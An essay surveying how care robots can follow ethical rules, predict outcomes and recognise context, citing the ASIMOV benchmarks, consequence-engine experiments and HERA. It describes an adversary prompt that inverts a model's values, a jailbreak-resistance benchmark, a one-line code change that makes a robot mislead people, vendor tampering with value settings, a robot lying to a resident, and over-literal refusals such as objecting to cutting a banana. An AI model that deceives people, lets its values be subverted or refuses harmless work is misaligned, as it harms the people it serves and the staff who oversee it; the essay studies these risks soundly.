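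Designers can give a language model rules in plain English, without formal notation. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recall that in 2009, roboticists who were asked about Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics said they could not build them into robots because nobody knew how to program a law written in English. Now a designer can put the text of the rules before every request to the model that controls the robot. Sermanet and colleagues call such a text a constitution.

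They also had models write the constitutions. The process starts with an ordinary picture of a home or office, usually taken by a robot's camera. One model proposes a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The first model then writes a job for the robot in that scene, some good and bad instructions, and a rule that would prevent the bad ones. A picture with a chainsaw added to a table led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A program then assembles a constitution from a long list of such rules, adding each one only if the constitution does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.

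In a further step, a model amends the rules. It generates a case in which following a rule would be wrong, writes an amendment to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more cases. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot that followed it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

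To compare constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of test questions drawn from altered pictures, hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas. In one, a robot chef receives the instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model has to say whether the instruction violates the constitution, and it scores a point if its answer matches people's view of whether the instruction is undesirable. In a second, "adversary" version, the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution strictly. This imitates a model whose own values have gone wrong. These are some of the scores, all for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of 2024:

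| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amending | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| The same 128 rules after ten rounds of amending | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Two rules appealing to what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |

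The 84.3 per cent is the best average among 339 constitutions, so some of its lead may be luck. In normal conditions, the long constitution beat having no constitution by about four points, and two rules about a good person did slightly better. The long constitution was far ahead only when an adversary prompt reversed the model's sense of good and bad. Even that comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of constitutions, because a model without one had to say whether the instruction was desirable, and the prompt had told it to get that question wrong. Detailed rules therefore seem more useful for protecting against a model's bad judgement than for improving good judgement.

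Amending rules does not reliably improve them. It raised the score of the 128 generated rules by almost ten points but lowered the score of Asimov's laws by more than seven. Most of that fall came in the adversary version, perhaps because "minimise harm" leaves more to the model's judgement than "do not injure".

Sermanet and colleagues do not propose one constitution for all robots. A factory may want its robots to stop moving when people are nearby, but a hospital robot has to work near them. The researchers want people to review and edit the text before any robot uses it. That would be hard with the best-scoring constitution, which runs to about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel. A set of 32 rules with about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3 per cent, and a care home's staff could read it in a quarter of an hour.

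Judging an instruction is also easier than obeying a rule while looking at a real scene. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. The three leading models of September 2025 averaged 92.3 per cent when they had to name the most likely injury in a written scene. In another test, the models received a rule about the robot's body, such as a 20-kilogram lifting limit, and had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6 and 75 per cent of the answers broke the rule. The rule was in plain English, but the models also had to work out from the picture what an object weighed or whether a gripper could hold it.

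Newer models are better at this. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's July 2026 model follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. It stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear. Google released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with the model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says the benchmark measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Asking for help is probably the most useful of these skills for the care-home robot. In November, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) covered a fourth benchmark, which deals with attempts to persuade robots to ignore their safeguards.

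Recent models still behave better when answering written questions than when controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models on six everyday situations, both as written questions and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But the results do show that a high score on written questions about refusals is weak evidence that a robot will respect a refusal when caring for someone.

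In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases and elsewhere explains the reasons for acting in a certain way. Anthropic wrote it for a language model, but a care home could write its robot's rules the same way, with a flat ban on force and an explanation of why residents' refusals matter.

### Rules from governments

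Some rules will come from outside the home, such as the ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots that China's science ministry issued on 30 November 2026 (*China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, People's Daily, 2026). Under the guidelines, robots should carry prominent markers that identify them as robots, and they must not imitate people in ways that could cause confusion. Developers should make it possible for a person to suspend, adjust or end what the robot is doing. Robots for children, old people and people with disabilities should not encourage over-reliance or manipulate their users' emotions.

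Two days later, the industry ministry announced plans for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. According to a Xinhua report, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a humanoid would have to keep indicating that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on. It would need the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, and a single control that turns off its emotional mode. Manufacturers would have to encrypt biometric data, delete stored data on time and give each machine a unique code that nobody can alter. The standard would also limit "excessive" emotional companionship and ban robots from inducing emotional dependence. The detailed wording has not yet been written, and the ministry is taking comments on the plan until 9 December. The standard is part of a larger programme of at least 100 humanoid robot standards by 2028, which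 the ministry proposed in August, according to *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

An inspector could check many of these requirements in an afternoon, such as whether the robot indicates that it is a robot and whether the control turns off the emotional mode. Confirmation before intimate contact is harder to check, because the inspector can verify that the robot waits for a yes, but not that a resident with dementia understood what she was agreeing to.

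Nobody can test for "excessive" companionship until somebody has decided how much is too much. Like Kaplow's ban on excessive speed, the standard leaves that decision to whoever judges the case afterwards. A fixed limit of, say, two hours of conversation a day would be easy to check, but it would cut off a resident whose family lives abroad and who enjoys the company. It would also permit ninety minutes a day with a resident who has stopped going down to dinner because of the robot. It would be better to have the robot notify a member of staff after two hours, because staff know the resident and can judge whether anything is wrong.

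### Where rules fail, and what can be said for them

Even the most carefully written rules will not cover every case. Suppose the resident accepts the tablet, puts it in her mouth, and spits it into a napkin as the robot turns to leave. She has not refused, so none of the three rules applies. The definition of permission above allows anything that no rule forbids, so the robot may continue its round. Designers can choose the opposite default and have the robot stop and call the nurse whenever no rule covers the situation. This is safer at the bedside but causes more interruptions. It also would not help in this case, because the robot has recorded the tablet as taken and does not detect that the situation falls outside its rules.

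The best defence of rules here is that their gaps are predictable. If the staff know that the robot only checks whether the tablet reaches the resident's mouth, they can check napkins for tablets that were spat out. A robot that used its own judgement might notice a spat-out tablet on some evenings and miss it on others, so the nurse would find it harder to know when to check.

Rules also cover cases in which the people who wrote them would not have wanted them to apply. A famous example is a ban on vehicles in a public park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed in 1958. Hart was interested in borderline cases, such as whether roller skates are vehicles. But the ban also clearly covers an ambulance coming for someone who has collapsed in the park, and almost everybody thinks the ambulance should drive in. Similarly, a care home may forbid its robot to enter a bedroom without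 the resident's permission, which would keep the robot out when a resident has fallen behind her closed door and cannot answer.

A home should write the exceptions it can think of into its rules. For instance, the robot could open the door if it has heard a fall and the resident has not replied to two calls. But there will always be other exceptions. Sermanet and colleagues put their 128 rules through ten rounds of amendments, which made them about 24 times as long, and still concluded that no constitution can be perfect because nobody can foresee every case.

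The case for following rules even in situations nobody foresaw rests on accountability. A robot cannot answer for its conduct afterwards the way an ambulance driver who crosses the grass can. If it stayed outside the door because of a written rule, the home can find out who wrote and approved the rule, and can change it the next day for every robot it owns. If it stayed outside because a model weighed the resident's privacy against her safety that evening, the home will find it much harder to tell whose decision that was or what to correct. Accountability does not help the woman on the floor, so the robot should also call a nurse whenever a resident does not answer.

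Sometimes a robot applies a rule in a sense that the rule's author never intended. Sermanet and colleagues had a model watch a video call and check people's instructions against a constitution. It correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but it also objected to cutting a banana, because one of its rules protected fragile items. It objected to cutting an egg as well, on the ground that an egg is a living thing, but Sermanet and colleagues count this as a moral disagreement, not an error. The survey's rule that a robot should always ask again could be misapplied in the same way, since it was presumably not meant to make the robot keep asking indefinitely.

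Sermanet and colleagues respond that a model needs common sense to interpret its rules. A current language model will usually understand that "ask again" means once or twice. But the more freely a model interprets its rules, the less anyone can predict from them what the robot will do. For example, a robot that can interpret "tell the nurse within five minutes" may decide on a busy evening that the nurse would rather not know.

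Literal rules are easy to check. An inspector can stage twenty refusals of medication and count how often the robot tells the nurse in time, and for some rules engineers can prove that the software will obey. If the rule is "tell the nurse if it matters", two inspectors could watch the same twenty refusals and disagree about whether the robot followed it in half of them. For the few rules on which a resident's safety depends, being able to check compliance is worth some foolish results, such as the robot reporting every evening that a resident who is in hospital has missed her tablet. The home can correct these as they turn up.

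## Predicting and comparing outcomes

An outcome-based robot lists its possible actions, predicts the likely results of each, scores those results and takes the action with the best score. It can therefore distinguish between someone refusing a vitamin and someone refusing a heart drug, whereas a robot with a rule to report every refusal would report both.

An action can turn out in several ways, so its score is usually an average over the possible outcomes, with the likelier ones counting for more. This average is the action's expected value:

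EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here a is an action, such as reminding the resident, and o is one of its possible outcomes. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the robot takes the action, V(o) is the value somebody has given the outcome, and Σ means adding up the products for all the outcomes. Suppose a reminder has a 60 per cent chance of success, worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance of only annoying her, worth −5. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so reminding her is better than doing nothing if doing nothing is worth 0. Someone could check the 60 per cent against the home's records, but not the −5, because that is a judgement about how much annoyance matters.

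### Robots around a hole

The robot that Sharkey preferred to call a safety system, which kept others out of a hole, chose its actions by predicting and comparing their outcomes. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave it a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which they called a consequence engine. Their example has a robot and a person both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible moves and scores the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

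| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move that is least dangerous for the person, in this case bumping into her. Adding the two columns would give the same answer, since 8 is the lowest total. But if a collision scored 6 for each of them, a robot that used the total would stand still and let her fall. The designer therefore has to choose both the scores and how to compare them.

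The experiments used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second e-puck acted as a proxy human. It could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. Every half second, the first robot simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds into the future, assuming the proxy human would keep going in a straight line. It relied on an overhead tracking system for the robots' positions and on a laptop to run the simulator. On its own, the robot avoided the hole in every run. With one proxy human in danger, it left its route, blocked the proxy's path and turned it aside in every run.

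Winfield and colleagues then sent two proxy humans towards the hole at once and ran the experiment 33 times. Winfield reports in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) that the robot saved one of them in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. There was time to save one, but the robot sometimes started towards the first, switched to the second and reached neither. The researchers had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists should write it.

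The robot made each choice with no memory of the last one. This helped when one proxy was in danger, because each new simulation corrected the errors of the one before, but when two were in danger, the robot could keep switching between them. Whom to save first may well be a question for ethicists, but hardly anyone would defend saving nobody. A rule to finish a rescue once begun would probably have prevented many of the 14 failures.

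*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a second design, which puts the simulation in a separate "Ethical Layer" that checks a robot's plans before it acts. Vanderelst and Winfield tested it on Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, with some standing in for humans. The layer predicted which of two places a proxy human was walking to from the direction of its gaze, then compared five destinations for its own robot by how far from danger everyone would end up. When two proxy humans walked towards separate dangers, the layer added their scores together, and the robot went to the slower one, which was further from danger. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this. The sensible plan was to stop the one closest to danger and then go after the other, but the layer scored only one action at a time, so it never evaluated a plan with two rescues.

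These early results come from experiments in an almost empty arena, with robots standing in for people. Later work has refined the design more than it has tested it. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues kept the simulation but stopped adding up the scores. Their robot first compares options by the danger to the person, and considers other measures only if the options are about equally good on that one. This reasoning is easier for people to follow, and a program can check it. But someone must still set the thresholds for "about equally good", and a stricter threshold for the robot's own safety makes it more likely to protect itself. The experiments again used a robot in place of the person, and the paper reports one demonstration of each situation.

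*Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) describes a test in which two robots with consequence engines approached each other. One time in five, they moved into each other's way and did a short "dance", as people do in corridors. A robot faces the same difficulty with a resident who has learned how it behaves, because what she does next depends on what she expects it to do.

### Whether to tell the nurse

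A care robot deciding whether to tell a nurse about a refused tablet needs numbers for the likely effects, but it doesn't need a simulation. Suppose a missed dose has probability p of causing harm that the home scores as 100. Telling the nurse reduces the resident's privacy and autonomy, a harm scored as 3, and for simplicity we assume it always prevents the harm from the missed dose. Saying nothing then has an expected harm of 100p, so the robot should tell the nurse only if p exceeds 0.03. If the nurse succeeds only half the time, telling her has an expected harm of 3 + 50p, and the threshold rises to 0.06.

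The answer also depends on which actions the robot considers. We again assume that the nurse always succeeds, but now the robot can also give a later reminder, which causes 1 unit of annoyance and works 60 per cent of the time. The reminder's expected harm, including annoyance, is 1 + 40p.

| Chance of harm | Accept the refusal | Remind her later | Tell the nurse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
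| 1% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | Accept |
| 3% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | Remind |
| 10% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | Tell |

The robot should now remind her if p is between about 0.017 and 0.05, and tell the nurse only if p is higher. If the designer forgot to include reminders, the robot would report people unnecessarily.

The scores of 100 for the harm and 3 for the report are harder to justify than the arithmetic. Only their ratio matters in the original calculation, and a robot could calculate correctly with very different ratios. A manager who fears a lawsuit might score the harm at 1,000, and the robot would then report any refusal with a risk above 0.3 per cent. A resident who hates staff discussing her might score the report at 20, and the robot would then report only refusals with a risk above 20 per cent.

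Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that a health worker or a database could supply the figures for harm and benefit. A pharmacist may know a lot about the effects of a missed dose, but not how much a particular resident values privacy. People in the American survey about refused medicine disagreed so much about privacy that a single figure of 3 would probably be wrong for many residents. The home could instead ask each resident, at a calm moment, which refusals the nurse should hear about. If a resident would want the nurse to know at a 5 per cent risk of harm but not at 1 per cent, her figure for privacy is between 1 and 5.

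In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) applies similar arithmetic to whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The operator sets the penalties, which in Derner's words "state a preference rather than an estimate". In the main example, the penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear one. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95 per cent. If the operator changed the penalty of 20 to 100, the threshold would be 99 per cent, and with 5 it would be 75 per cent.

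Derner tested the method on written instructions with three small language models. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, and it carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In two new kinds of workplace, its advantage was statistically significant in only half of the comparisons. Because the tests scored the method by the kind of costs it was built to minimise, they show that it does what an operator asks, but not whether the operator asked for the right thing.

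The probabilities are also hard to estimate. One way to get them from a language model is to ask it the same question ten times and count the answers, but it often gives the same answer every time. A unanimous vote always gives the same probability, and if that is below the threshold, the robot never acts without asking. This happened with two of the six model set-ups that Derner tried, although combining the vote with other ratings solved it. For the tablet, the robot has to tell a 2 per cent risk from a 4 per cent risk. If a home had records of 100 missed doses, an average of two would be harmful at the lower risk and four at the higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

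### A lie that does good

A robot that maximises total value may do something terrible to reach a good result, even if its numbers are accurate. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel give this as a reason not to rely on optimisation alone in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. HERA is a software library for judging a situation by several ethical principles. The designer describes the situation in a causal agency model, which lists the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, what the robot intends by each action, and a value for each action and consequence.

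In one of their cases, a care robot has to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise, but he is not interested. The robot could tell him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. He would believe this, feel motivated, exercise and become healthy. The false belief has a value of −1, health +5 and ill health −5. Lying therefore has a total value of 4 and not lying has a total of −5, so the utilitarian principle requires the lie.

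The principle of double effect forbids it. Under this principle, an action that has a bad effect is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The robot does not intend the bad effect.
3. It does intend some good effect.
4. The bad effect is not a means to the good one.
5. The good outweighs the bad.

The lie fails the fourth condition. HERA tests this by removing only the false belief from the model. Mr Smith then has no motivation, does not exercise and does not become healthy, so the false belief was the means to his health. HERA also includes a Pareto principle, which rules out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This principle permits both lying and not lying, because lying is better for Mr Smith's health and not lying is better for the truth of his beliefs.

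The fourth condition of double effect gives an awkward result when the robot reports a refusal. Suppose the designer assigns the −3 for lost privacy to the fact that the nurse knows. She can help only because she knows, so the bad effect is a means to the good one, and double effect forbids telling her. If the designer assigns the −3 to the resident's embarrassment instead, it is only a side effect, and the robot may tell the nurse, even though the situation at the bedside is the same. A principle that seems to protect people from calculation can therefore depend as heavily as calculation does on how the designer builds the model.

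A utilitarian could reply that the model leaves out some effects of lying to Mr Smith. He may find out and stop believing anything the robot tells him, including a fire warning. The designer could account for this by increasing the penalty for the false belief. With the values above, the lie stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 10. But at a penalty of 11, a lie that did twice as much for his health would be acceptable. Any finite penalty can be outweighed in this way, so a designer who wants to exclude such lies altogether has to add a rule forbidding them. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), which applies ethical principles to whole plans, lets designers classify an action as bad in itself even if none of its effects are bad.

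Prediction is still useful. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield quotes in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. In her view, the hole robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration. This is a much weaker claim than saying it can choose the right action all things considered.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that people have to build HERA's models by hand and that the models don't represent who is affected. Like the break-even calculation for rules, HERA therefore cannot account for the possibility that the home benefits at a resident's expense.

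As a step towards models that a robot can learn, one proposal lets the robot be unsure what people value. The robot holds several models with different values and changes its confidence in each when someone praises or criticises a result. In the proposal's example, criticism is four times as likely if the result is bad as if it is not. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that reporting a refusal is bad. One complaint from the resident raises the probability to 80 per cent and a second raises it to 94 per cent. Thanks from the nurse then lower it to 80 per cent, though they should not change the robot's estimate of how much the resident minds.

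### What the model leaves out

Winfield's robot could allow only for what was in its model, which was limited to positions, speeds and a hole that the researchers had programmed in. If they had moved the hole, the robot would not have responded. Many newer robots use world models, learned from experience, to predict how an action will change a scene. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that a model trained to predict success at a task may omit facts that matter only for safety. For instance, a model that has learned which approach gets a resident to swallow the most tablets may contain nothing about whether the resident was frightened.

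Choosing the option with the best score also makes errors worse, because a planner tends to pick actions whose results the model overrates. Suppose two ways of offering a tablet are equally good, and the model rates each 10 points too high or 10 points too low with equal probability. In three cases out of four it overrates at least one of them, and the robot picks an overrated one. On average, its choice looks 5 points better than it is. With 30 such options, the chosen one will almost certainly look 10 points better than it is. One remedy is to deduct points from options whose scores are uncertain.

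Small harms can also add up unnoticed. According to *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), consequence engines evaluate single actions or short plans, and a robot should also keep a running measure of how far its behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. Without this measure, a robot might give someone eight reminders in an evening because each one seems worth the slight annoyance, even though eight together amount to harassment.

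The main reply to these objections is that the models are improving. *Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that predict future video frames or states of a scene and use these predictions to choose what to do. Predictions about people also no longer have to assume that they walk in straight lines. In *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a language model plays someone whose household robot sometimes acts unasked. The simulated person may correct the robot, go along with what it did or drop their own plan. This is much closer to how a resident might react, though a real person may still respond differently from a simulated one.

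Robots can also check their predictions against what happens. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) found that mismatches between a robot's predicted future and the real one often coincided with task failures, such as a missed grasp. Frequent checking made the hole robot reliable with one proxy human, and it would work for a resident who turns left when the robot expected her to turn right. Checking helps less with effects that no sensor detects. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) cautions researchers not to present measurements such as force or spillage as direct evidence about injury, and humiliation is harder to measure than force or spillage. Some effects are also irreversible by the time the robot detects them, such as the nurse learning something the robot told her.

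### One changed line

A robot that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with a version of the shell game. One Nao robot played the human, who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which would win. A second Nao, the assistant, had this information. If the player headed for the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right one.

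The assistant scored each of its possible actions by the predicted result for the human, q_h. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed only the line of code that set this score. When they replaced q_h with q_e, the predicted result for the assistant itself, it went to the winning button and ignored what the human wanted. When they used −q_h, it pointed players who were about to win to the wrong button and left the losing ones alone.

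Vanderelst and Winfield first concluded that ethical robots were worth having but that laws would have to prevent their misuse. A later version of their paper (2018) was more pessimistic. They worried about dishonest manufacturers, about users or engineers who choose bad settings and, above all, about hackers. They doubted that encrypting the ethical rules, or having the robot verify them with a secure server, would stop a determined attacker. Any robot can be hacked, but they argued that an explicitly ethical one is easier to turn into a weapon because a few rules control its behaviour. They therefore had serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

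The demonstration is convincing, but the conclusion is weaker now than it was in 2018. Leaving out the ethics only protects people if it also leaves out the ability to predict what will happen to them, and robots now use prediction for ordinary jobs such as putting a cup in a cupboard. An attacker could add the missing line of code. Keeping the ethics in a few lines also helps defenders. Vanderelst and Winfield had argued for a separate Ethical Layer partly because people could inspect and verify it independently of the rest of the robot. In a care home, a robot that fails such a check can go back to carrying tablets and passing every refusal to the nurse.

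A reversed sign is the easiest kind of tampering to catch because the robot starts doing obvious harm. But a company that sold both the robot and a paid alert service could lower the penalty for telling the nurse from 3 to 1. The robot would then report refusals at a third of the risk previously needed to trigger a report, and it would just look conscientious to the staff. To catch this, the home would need its own signed copy of the values and someone to compare it regularly with those running on the robot.

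## Recognising what matters in a situation

When a robot relies on rules or predictions, somebody has decided in advance which facts it will take into account. Contextual judgement is for dealing with the facts that nobody listed. Suppose the robot brings a resident her medication and finds a woman it doesn't recognise sitting by the bed. It has been told to deliver the medication but has no instructions about visitors. A good carer would hesitate to name the drug aloud, because the visitor may not know about the resident's illness.

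To handle this well, the robot has to know that people's medicines are private, notice that this matters now because a visitor is present, and act on it, perhaps by asking the resident whether she would like to talk privately. A robot can do one of these things without the others. It may correctly say, when asked, that it shouldn't discuss medicines in front of visitors, but then discuss them in front of one an hour later because nothing prompted it to consider who was there. Or it may notice the visitor and carry on regardless, because its task is to deliver the tablet.

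In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) define moral sensitivity as the ability to identify the morally relevant features of a situation and use them as the basis for action. They consider it the foundation of moral competence, since good reasoning doesn't help an agent that has missed the relevant facts.

Knowledge of norms is the easiest of these abilities to test, and models have had a lot of it for some time. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested five models on cases where people kept or broke one of five norms. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered correctly in 98.75 per cent of written cases and 92.5 per cent of cases shown in pictures. The models did worse on metanorms, which concern how people should enforce other norms. The study covered only a few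 norms, but ignorance of the norm is probably not why a robot would embarrass a resident in front of her visitor.

### Whether a list can cover everything relevant

A designer could add a rule that the robot must be discreet about a resident's medication when visitors are present, but the rule would need exceptions. The robot need not be discreet if the visitor is the daughter who collects the resident's prescriptions, unless the two of them have just quarrelled about the drug. Particularists expect such exceptions to continue indefinitely, because other facts in a situation can defeat a reason, strengthen it or enable it to count at all.

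The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Richard Holton a version of particularism in which some principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all. This should worry designers more than the view that there are no moral principles. If Holton's version is right, a care home that writes a new rule after every mistake will end up with a good explanation of all its past cases but may still be unprepared for the next one.

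Holton also suggests that sound principles contain a hidden clause, "that's it". Lying is wrong if an action is a lie and that's it, meaning that no other principle supersedes this one in the circumstances. A rule of this kind can be short and true. But before the robot can apply it, it has to establish that nothing else in the room matters, and that is the judgement the rule was supposed to replace. (The difficulty is close to what AI researchers call the frame problem.)

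John McDowell, whose work inspired many particularists, compares moral knowledge to perception. He describes someone who knows what to do as "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way". In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) draws on McDowell and others in the Aristotelian tradition to argue that machines are unlikely to become fully competent, because they lack the shared form of life that lets people learn appropriately from moral examples. Graff allows that artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity matters less. These areas might include reception work, but probably not bedside care.

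Generalists, who think morality rests on principles, reply that reasons can depend on context in a regular way. On one reading of Kant, someone's happiness counts in favour of an act if the act is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. This dependence on context can be stated in one sentence. The comparison with perception doesn't show that there are no rules either, since fluent speakers can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar consists of rules they couldn't state.

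Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge go further and argue that moral skill would be impossible without such regularity. Experience can prepare someone for new cases, they say, only if a finite number of considerations can count as reasons and a finite number of things can enable or defeat those reasons. Critics answer that people gain knowledge in other areas without principles, and that moral skill may fail in completely new circumstances.

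The generalist reply is only partly encouraging for a robot that learns from cases. Some stable pattern must connect the cases the robot has learned from with those it will meet, but even a finite pattern may have ten thousand exceptions, too many for anyone to write down and perhaps too many to appear in the training data.

### A network trained on moral cases

In 1999, Jonathan Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. The philosopher Marcello Guarini took up the suggestion with a small network called the Moral Case Classifier. In every case it received, Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die, with six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network read each case one phrase at a time and kept a record of its earlier processing as a kind of working memory. Guarini trained it to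 output 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. In simulations published in 2013, he used 59 cases for training and another 267 for testing.

The network behaved as if it had learned something like a rule against killing, although nobody had given it one or specified which cases were alike. It classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, even though every training case included more detail. Guarini also tested a case in which Jill does something to Jack to free herself from a burden imposed on her, with a meaningless input in place of the verb. The network classified this as permissible, but when Jill killed Jack to escape the burden, it classified the case as impermissible.

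The network's internal representations were more surprising, because they placed killing to escape a burden closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the final answer was impermissible. Guarini's explanation is that killing always counted against an act and escaping a burden always counted for it, but the weight of each changed between processing stages. This in-between position would be hard to explain if the network had treated "killing to escape a burden" as an indivisible whole. He calls considerations like killing and escaping a burden contributory standards, and they resemble Ross's prima facie duties. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he had already doubted that neural networks would support Dancy's kind of particularism.

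So the network learned from cases without explicit moral rules, as Dancy had hoped, but what it learned looks a lot like rules. This is modest evidence about morality, because Guarini chose the right answers for the training cases, and any regularity in the network may reflect regularity in his choices. It is even weaker evidence about noticing what matters, because Guarini had already picked out every phrase the network received as possibly relevant. A care-home version would receive "refuses", "confused since Tuesday" and "visitor present" as ready-made inputs, but much of a real robot's difficulty is extracting them from a camera image and an afternoon's conversation.

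### Unspoken norms in everyday tasks

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice and act on norms that nobody mentions. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, a planner can reach its goal whether it follows or breaks an unstated norm. For instance, it may have to get to a bin across a road with a marked crossing in view, wash its hands at a sink where a tap is running, or help a friend find a ball that is in someone else's bedroom.

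The planner receives a first-person picture, a copy with the objects numbered, and a list of 18 kinds of action, such as taking an object, knocking on a door, speaking to someone or waiting. Only its actions count towards the score, so a planner that jumps the queue has broken the norm even if it writes about good manners first. The researchers confirmed that every scene has a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and keeps the norm.

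The planners were three general-purpose models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each attempted every scene under three conditions: with no guidance, with a reminder of the category of norm ("Please follow traffic rules"), and with the specific rule (use the crossing). Each condition had 1,650 trials.

| Guidance | Norm kept | Norm kept and goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
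| Category of norm | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without guidance, the planners reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials. In 779 trials, nearly half, they reached it by breaking the norm. The category reminder raised compliance by 19 points just by bringing the subject up, since "Please follow traffic rules" contains nothing that these models didn't already know. Stating the rule had an even larger effect in some tasks. Planners respected the privacy of the bedroom in 0.7 per cent of trials without guidance and in 71.3 per cent once they had the rule.

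The design of the test probably explains some of the low scores. Without guidance, no planner put the mop back after cleaning the floor or washed the bowl after eating the bread. Plenty of considerate people would leave the bowl until later, and Zhao and colleagues give no human scores for comparison. The planners' standard instructions also focused on completing the task, and the worked example of a confident plan was to walk up to a table and take some bread. This may have led them to plan for the goal and little else. But it does little to excuse crossing the road away from the pedestrian crossing, and a care-home robot's instructions will usually be about tasks too.

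### Pointing out the facts

With Gemini 3 Pro as the planner, Zhao and colleagues also compared several kinds of help.

| Help | Goal reached | Norm kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Note written by a small model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
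| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

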